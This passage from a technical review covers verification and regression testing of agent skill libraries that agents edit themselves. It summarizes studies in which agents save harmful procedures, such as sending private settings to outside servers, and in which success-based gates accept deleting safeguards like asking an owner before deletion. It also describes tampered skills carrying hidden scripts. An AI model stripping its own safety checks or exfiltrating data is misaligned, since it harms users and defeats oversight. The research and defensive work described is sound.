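| Formal | A machine-checked proof covers the list | Those outside the list |

The best argument for the rule is that a verification level applies to a particular text. If an agent could rewrite a tested skill in place, the skill would keep its level even though nobody had tested the new instructions. Metere also argues that people who have to approve every irreversible action soon start approving without looking. Verification lets them concentrate on unchecked skills, but only if the verified skills don't change.

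Requiring verification after each edit limits what the agent can learn. Suppose it discovers that a deployment skill uses an outdated command. It can remember the correction for the rest of the conversation, but other sessions will keep using the old command until someone verifies the new version. If the new version enters the library unverified, it will need approval for every irreversible action, including those the old version could take without approval. Consecutive versions of the public skills that Wang and colleagues studied were typically less than three days apart, so an actively maintained skill might need verification twice a week.

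An automated test between sessions could reduce the delay, and Metere allows for one, but the new verification would only be as good as that test. Metere's test compares a list of the changes made to a set of files or other objects with a list of the actions the system recorded as approved and completed. The skill passes if the two lists contain the same operations on the same targets. In simulations with deliberately added faults, the test caught every unlogged change and every action on the wrong target.

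It does not check how the agent carried out an operation. Metere acknowledges that writing the wrong content to an approved file would pass. The fast handover would also pass if the log recorded it as a movement to the person's hand, because the operation and the target are the same at 0.10 and 0.40 m/s.

The rule also applies to each skill separately. The system would treat the faster `move_to` as a new skill and require verification, but `hand_over_to_person` would keep its level. Metere's manifest, the signed description that comes with each skill, has five required fields, and none of them records which versions of other skills were present during verification.

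### Rewording and changed instructions

A rule that voids an approval after any edit can be enforced by comparing content hashes, without interpreting the edit. The drawback is that correcting a spelling mistake voids the approval just as adding a new payment instruction does.

Suppose a skill tells the agent to "check the total before submitting the report". One edit changes this to "before submitting the report, check the total", which means the same thing. Another changes "before" to "after", which defeats the purpose of the check. Both edits produce a hash that looks unrelated to the original hash, because hash functions are designed so that a small change in the input produces a very different output. A reviewer can't tell from the hashes which edit is harmless, or even that both edits are small.

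Liu, Wu and Li (2026), in *Per-Component Skill Identity*, describe a *fingerprint* that stays similar when the text stays similar. It treats a skill's written instructions, code and tool declarations as separate components and processes each in the same way:

1. A model converts the component into an embedding of 768 numbers, which represents a direction in a space with 768 dimensions.
2. The system divides that space with 320 random planes and records a 1 or a 0 for each plane, depending on which side the embedding falls.
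3. To compare two versions of a component, it calculates the share of the 320 bits that match.

If 32 bits differ, for example, the similarity is 0.90. On average, the similarity is 1 − θ/180, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings in degrees. Unrelated components in the researchers' test set were typically about 57 degrees apart, so roughly 68% of their bits matched. The researchers therefore count two skills as near copies only if their overall similarity is at least 0.85.

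The fingerprint recognized 49 or 50 of 50 rewritten skills, depending on the run, including some whose code a model had translated into another programming language. It also matched 335 of 360 tampered skills to a harmless skill on file, usually the one the attacker had started from. Only 3 of 44 malicious skills found in public use matched a harmless skill on file, so the method helps less when there is no known original.

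A reviewer can use a match to find the relevant earlier approval, and the separate scores for code and instructions suggest where the text changed most. In one group of attacks, the attackers added a harmful script and a line telling the agent to run it. Code similarity fell to about 0.90, while instruction similarity stayed near 0.97. In another group, the attackers mainly edited the instructions, and code similarity stayed at 0.997.

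Liu and colleagues recommend starting the recheck with every component whose exact hash has changed, then checking how it interacts with the unchanged ones. They compared 262 tampered skills with their originals and found edited instructions in 252. All 252 scored above 0.85 for similarity to the originals, and the lowest score was 0.872. A reviewer who skipped components that looked nearly identical would have missed every one of these edits, including the lines that triggered the harmful scripts. The researchers haven't measured how much work this approach would save.

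Somebody still has to judge whether the changed text means the same thing. OpenClaw does this when it shortens an oversized skill. One model call rewrites the skill, and a separate call checks the two versions rule by rule for anything the rewrite dropped, weakened or added. If the comparison still finds a problem after one attempt at repair, OpenClaw keeps the original. OpenClaw describes this check only for shortening skills, but it could also help a reviewer separate rewording from changed instructions after other edits.

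### One edit and five lost approvals

Neither the exact hash nor the fingerprint of `hand_over_to_person` reflects the change to `move_to`. To close this gap, a library can calculate a hash that also covers everything the skill uses:

H(s) = hash(text of s, H(d₁), …, H(dₙ))

Here d₁ to dₙ are the skills that s uses directly. Each skill's hash covers its own dependencies in the same way, so a change anywhere in the chain also changes the hash of s. Git uses the same idea to give an entire folder a single hash.

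In the robot library, `move_to` uses no other skill, so its H depends only on its own text. `hand_over_to_person` uses `move_to`, so its H depends on its own text and on H(`move_to`). When the agent changes the default speed in `move_to`, both values change. If the engineer's approval of the handover is tied to H, that approval no longer applies, and the handover can't run until somebody reviews it again.

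The same edit changes H for `pick`, `place` and `pour`, so changing one number voids all five approvals. At 15 minutes per review, an engineer would need an hour and a quarter to redo them. If the agent adjusted `move_to` every working day, the reviews would take more than six hours a week, and the engineer might well start approving changes without looking at them.

The problem would be worse in larger libraries. The public skill windows-95-web-designer leads to 1,938 other components. If each changed once a year, the skill would lose its approval about five times a day. In the circle of 140 bitcoin skills, each skill's hash would depend on itself. The library would have to hash the whole circle as one unit, and an edit to any member would void all 140 approvals.

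To reduce the work of reviewing, the library could collect a week's edits to `move_to` and release them together, which would require five reviews instead of 25. Comparing the old and new hashes down the chain would also show the reviewer that only `move_to` had changed, so each review could begin with that edit. Meanwhile, the handover could stay pinned to the approved version of `move_to`, if the library can run two versions at once.

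Even this hash can cover only dependencies recorded in the library, and most public skills don't declare theirs. It would also miss changes outside the library, such as a new version of the language model or a redesigned website.

### Writing down what each caller needs

Many of these reviews would be unnecessary if the library knew what each caller relied on. Suppose the engineer writes two conditions for `move_to`:

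- **Accuracy:** the gripper stops within one centimetre of the target.
- **Speed:** the arm stays at or below 0.10 m/s unless the caller asks for another speed.

All four callers need `move_to` to meet the accuracy condition, but only `pour` and `hand_over_to_person` need it to meet the speed condition. After an edit, the library tests `move_to` against both conditions, and the results determine which approvals it renews.

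| Edit to `move_to` | Condition it breaks | Approvals to renew |
|---|---|---|
| A tidier calculation of the path | Neither | 1 (`move_to`) |
| A default speed of 0.40 m/s | Speed | 3 (`move_to`, `pour`, `hand_over_to_person`) |
| Stopping two centimetres above the target | Accuracy | 5 (all) |

To make this work with hashes, the library would calculate each caller's hash from the caller's text and the conditions it needs `move_to` to meet, instead of the full text of `move_to`. The caller's approval would then last as long as `move_to` met those conditions.

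Xia and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, the *verifiable skill contract*. The contract lists criteria such as permitted inputs, expected changes and test cases. A separate checker compares these criteria with evidence from a run and returns a pass, a fail, an inconclusive result or a checker error. The skill's own report of success doesn't count. The researchers found such contracts mainly in research systems and warn that overly rigid ones can reject behavior that suits the situation.

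An incomplete contract is more dangerous here. If the engineer never thought of the speed condition, the 0.40 m/s edit would appear to break nothing, and the handover would keep its approval. With the hash that covers every dependency, the handover would at least have gone back to a reviewer.

A library could therefore use the narrower recheck only for callers whose conditions a person has reviewed and accepted as complete. Other callers would lose their approval whenever a dependency changed. Skills that can injure someone or move money might stay under the broader rule permanently, since a missed condition would be far worse than an extra review. The library also has to store the conditions where the agent can't edit them, as it does with a regression suite.

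### Impact analysis in functional safety

Engineers who build safety-critical systems already have to decide how much to recheck after a change. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It requires an *impact analysis*, an assessment of how a proposed software change could affect safety. The process starts with an authorized request that describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it might affect. Engineers then use the analysis to determine whether they need to reassess the hazards and which stages of development and testing they have to repeat.

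Under the standard's guidance, engineers may verify only the changed module again, all the affected modules, or the complete system. The choice depends on how many modules the change affects, how critical they are and what kind of change it is. The standard recommends the wider checks more strongly for systems with higher safety requirements.

For the robot arm, the tidier path calculation might need only a recheck of `move_to`, while the new speed would need a recheck of every skill that brings the arm close to a person. The engineer could see this without a written speed condition, because the request has to name the hazards that a change might affect, and the arm hitting someone would be near the top of any such list for this robot. Someone still has to list the hazards, but listing ways to hurt people is easier than listing everything each skill assumes.

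An office assistant's library could use a similar list of harms, such as paying the wrong person, deleting records or sending private information outside the company. Metere's manifests already require each skill to declare actions such as making payments, deleting files and publishing messages. Revising any skill that a payment skill uses could then trigger an impact analysis, even if the revised skill makes no payments itself. This rule would have flagged the new version of bank-wire before invoice-pay used it.

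IEC 61508 is written for modifications that people plan in advance, but Hermes may edit a skill minutes after detecting a problem. An agent could quickly draft the request and the impact analysis, but it would tend to miss the same hazards it missed when writing the edit. A person or a separate checker should therefore decide how much to retest.

The standard's 2010 edition also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any of its four safety levels except the lowest. A robot that had to meet a higher level would probably have to run with fixed skills, and its engineers would treat the agent's edits as proposals for the next release.

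## Skills that keep working and become less safe

The regression gates described earlier mostly check whether an agent still gets the right result. A skill can pass that check while leaking a password or deleting a file somebody needed.

### Tools that agents made and reused

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gave an early demonstration with tools that agents wrote for themselves. The researchers built 25 pairs of tasks and ran them with eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write and save a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second was similar but needed more care. For example, the new archive might contain a file name that makes the tool write outside the folder if it doesn't check file names.

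On average, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. The saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of second tasks, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check that the new situation required. Unsafe rates ranged from 56% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 76% for GPT-4o, although Gemini-2.5-Pro was also the judge. Repeating the first task as a regression test would probably have revealed neither problem, because that task didn't require the missing check.

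The main results include no agents that faced the second task without a saved tool, so they can't show how much of the danger came from reuse. Later work added before-and-after comparisons. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models stored experience from harmless tasks only, then sent them harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than before, on all three benchmarks. On one set of browser tasks, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%. Replacing the experience with other text of the same length kept the rates close to their original levels. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents learn how to proceed from completing tasks, but learn little about when to stop.

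### Following an unsafe procedure through a library

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent carries out a harmful request and saves the method as a skill. In one example, a user asks for a script that copies a project's private settings to an outside server, and asks the agent to keep it as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the settings out again, although nobody asked it to this time.

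Their test environment, SkillMisevo-Gym, starts every task in a new container with a new conversation. Only the skill library carries over. The benchmark has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each:

1. The agent does three malicious tasks, and the library updates.
2. It does three related harmless tasks, and the library updates again.
3. It repeats this cycle twice more with new tasks.
4. It does three last harmless tasks in a clean session that contains only the exported skills.

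Before using a harmless task, the researchers checked that an agent with no saved skills completed a reference run without causing harm. They then tracked whether the agent wrote an unsafe procedure into a skill, whether it retrieved that skill in a later task, and whether it caused harm in that later task.

One model call judges whether the agent did something harmful, and a separate call judges whether it finished the useful work, regardless of any harm. A task can therefore count as both successful and unsafe. A third judgment rates each skill's text from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe. On 450 recorded runs, the verdicts of an independent judge, Grok-4.5, matched the majority of three human annotators 93.6% of the time.

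### How far the harm traveled

Mao and colleagues tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with several methods of updating skills. All four ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results compare agent software and update methods but can't show how other models would behave.

All 21 combinations of agent and method wrote unsafe skills. In the clean session, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm. The table shows Grok-4.5's results for two agents, as shares of the 75 tasks in the clean sessions. EvoSkill, AutoSkill and SkillsVote are update methods, like SkillClaw and SkillOpt.

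| Update method | Claude Code: unsafe skill retrieved | Claude Code: harm | OpenClaw: unsafe skill retrieved | OpenClaw: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (library unchanged) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EvoSkill | 53.3% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| AutoSkill | 49.3% | 18.7% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| SkillsVote | 42.7% | 16.0% | 14.7% | 4.0% |
| SkillOpt | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SkillClaw | 0% | 0% | 5.3% | 0% |

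With EvoSkill, the share of malicious tasks that Hermes carried out rose from 43.6% to 83.6%. Hermes's own background review raised it to 72.4%. EvoSkill's poor results may come from learning only from tasks that missed their goal. An agent that refuses a malicious task misses the task's harmful goal, so EvoSkill could treat the refusal as a defect to repair.

Updating the library led agents to complete more of the harmless tasks during learning in 15 of the 21 combinations, but also to carry out more of the malicious ones in 17. In one episode, Claude Code finished the last task on project scripts both with AutoSkill and with an unchanged library. Only the AutoSkill run sent private settings to an outside server, so a test that checked only completion would have scored the two runs equally.

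The malicious tasks seem to be the cause. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, harm in the clean sessions fell from an average of 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience is risky, because Zhao and colleagues tested agents on harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used harmless requests.

The exact rates are less certain. In a follow-up experiment on the amount of exposure, Claude Code with AutoSkill caused harm in 34.7% of clean-session tasks, compared with 16.0% in the main experiment under the same judge. The two combinations tested in the follow-up also had an average harm rate of 16% before any malicious task, although agents with unchanged libraries had stayed near zero in the main experiment. Harm also can't always be traced to a skill rated unsafe. OpenClaw with EvoSkill caused harm in more tasks than the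 number in which it retrieved such a skill.

### SafeEvolve and SafeEvolve-UP

Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, a mitigation that wraps around an existing update method. (*SafeEvolve* is also the title of a different 2026 paper, on evolving safety prompts and skills.) When the agent writes a skill, one model call gives it a risk score and marks the unsafe passages. A second call deletes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. SafeEvolve keeps the repaired skill if it still loads and has a lower risk score. If two attempts fail, the original skill enters the library with a warning attached.

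When agents reuse skills, SafeEvolve also ranks the skills by usefulness and risk, and retires a skill after two harmful uses or if its risk score reaches 0.6. This depends on detecting the harm, which a judge did in the experiment.

SafeEvolve-UP tries to preserve more of the useful work. It replays a small set of harmless tasks before accepting a repair, and it lowers a risky skill's priority or quarantines the skill before retiring it permanently.

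The researchers tested both on OpenClaw, with AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The table shows results averaged across the two methods over 150 clean-session tasks. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing protections for OpenClaw, and the utility-only control manages skills without safety information.

| Mitigation | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
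| Utility-only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm by 17.3 points but lowered task completion by 12.7, while SafeEvolve-UP cut harm by 16 points and lowered completion by only 1.3. Most of SafeEvolve's drop in completion came with AutoSkill, where it fell from 66.7% to 46.7%. SafeEvolve lowered completion by 0.4 points during the learning tasks, so measuring only those tasks would miss most of the drop.

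SafeEvolve clearly retrieved fewer unsafe skills than the other mitigations, but it prevented only slightly more harm. Its harm rate corresponds to six harmful tasks out of 150, compared with seven for SecureClaw and eight for SafeEvolve-UP. SecureClaw's agents also completed far more useful work than SafeEvolve's.

SafeEvolve is also poorly suited to repairing a skill that has lost a safety check. Its first model call compares a revision with earlier versions and can detect the loss, but the model that makes deletions isn't allowed to add checks, approvals or questions to the user. SafeEvolve could lower the skill's rank or retire it, but couldn't restore the check.

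### Why a gate can prefer the less safe version

Suppose `invoice-pay` asks the user for confirmation whenever a supplier's account number has changed, and an agent removes that step to save time. If only one invoice in 200 has a changed account number, a suite of 60 randomly chosen invoices will probably contain none. Even if one appears, a test that checks only whether the payment went out will pass. And if nobody is there to answer during testing, the old version will stop and wait, so removing the confirmation step will raise the score.

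*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured this effect in agents that edit their own prompts and rules. In a simulated computing service, an agent had to clear out old entries. On some tasks, its notes suggested a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The agent had four written safeguards, including a rule to ask the owner before deleting anything, and a limit of three steps per task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed all the ordinary tasks without the safeguards, but 30% with all four in place.

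The researchers then repeatedly proposed deleting a safeguard. Their strictest success-based gate accepted a deletion only if it brought a statistically significant gain in completed tasks. Starting from the full set, this gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete the rule about asking the owner. The gain was real, so a stricter significance test wouldn't have helped.

A larger test suite can make this worse. In another version, some owners never replied, so the rule about asking them lowered task success by about 15 points. On the tasks with a dangerous shortcut, all six runs kept harm at or below 5% when each decision used 20 tasks, but none did when it used 40. With 40 tasks, the gate could detect the smaller gain from deleting the rule, so it accepted the deletion.

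In 393 of their 411 runs, So and colleagues planted the deletions themselves, so the results show how gates respond to such edits, not how often agents propose them. Some systems do look for text to cut. *Branch2Skill* (2026) describes an optimizer that may delete redundant guidance, and its gate accepts any version that doesn't lower the validation scores. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) select skills for both pass rate and cost in *SkillMOO*. In two of the edits they analyzed, removing guidance that never triggered lowered the cost without raising the pass rate. They don't report what that guidance was for, but a rule for a rare emergency would look just as useless in most tests.

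SkillOpt is a partial counterexample. It accepts an edit only if the score rises, and Mao and colleagues warn that this gate could keep a harmful edit when the score rewards a harmful goal. But their original judge found no harm in SkillOpt's clean sessions with any agent, so the experiment didn't show the gate leading to later harm.

### What nobody has tested in shared skills

Neither *Your Agent May Misevolve* nor *Practice Makes Unsafe* tested edits to a skill that several other skills call. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao and colleagues, an agent made one tool and used it on one later task. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao and colleagues let agents revise skills and reuse them on many tasks, but didn't edit one skill and then rerun the others that call it. A third study, by So and colleagues, deleted rules from a single agent's instructions.

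The risk to callers is therefore an inference from how skills call each other. If `bank-wire` stopped confirming changed account numbers, every caller that used its newest version would lose that protection. Callers with their own confirmation step would still behave safely, and a test suite that covered only those callers would pass.

So and colleagues measured a similar effect among safeguards. On tasks with a trap, deleting one safeguard led to new harm in 1.6% of runs when the remaining safeguards still kept the agent safe, and in 42.2% when they didn't.

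### Cases where the right outcome is to stop

Shao and colleagues recommend running a safety-critical test suite before any self-made change goes live. For `invoice-pay`, such a suite could include these cases:

| Situation | Right outcome | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| The account number matches the last payment | Pay without asking | One correct payment and no question |
| The account number has changed | Ask, then follow the answer | The question comes before any payment |
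| Nobody answers the question | Leave the invoice unpaid and report it | No payment |
| The user only wants to know when an invoice is due | Answer | No payment and no other change |

A regression suite needs cases where the agent should proceed without asking as much as it needs cases where the agent should stop. If it tested only the latter, a payment skill that never paid anyone would pass. When Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals, their agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless ones.

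Each case should be scored separately for success and harm, and a gain in one shouldn't offset a loss in the other. The harm check has to cover everything the agent did, including data it sent and files it changed, because a correct final result can hide an extra action. Running the task in a clean session with and without the skill, as Mao and colleagues did, helps show whether the skill is responsible. The test also needs a real or simulated user to answer the agent's questions, and enough time for the agent to ask them.

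Overlapping safeguards need their own tests. A gate tried by So and colleagues accepted an edit only if the agent stayed safe when any one of its remaining safeguards was removed. In the three-step tasks, this kept every run safe but lowered task success by 35 points. Freezing only the rule about asking the owner also kept all six runs safe and lowered task success by five points. Skill-V's requirement that revisions copy protected constraints exactly works similarly, but somebody has to know which text to protect.

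The suite should run again whenever the model changes, even if no skill has. In experiments by So and colleagues, one agent misused other people's login details in only 2.5% of test runs, even though it had lost several safeguards. When they gave the same instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, the rate was 57.5%.

The test suite for a shared skill also needs safety cases from each caller, such as the handover's test of the robot arm's speed near a person.
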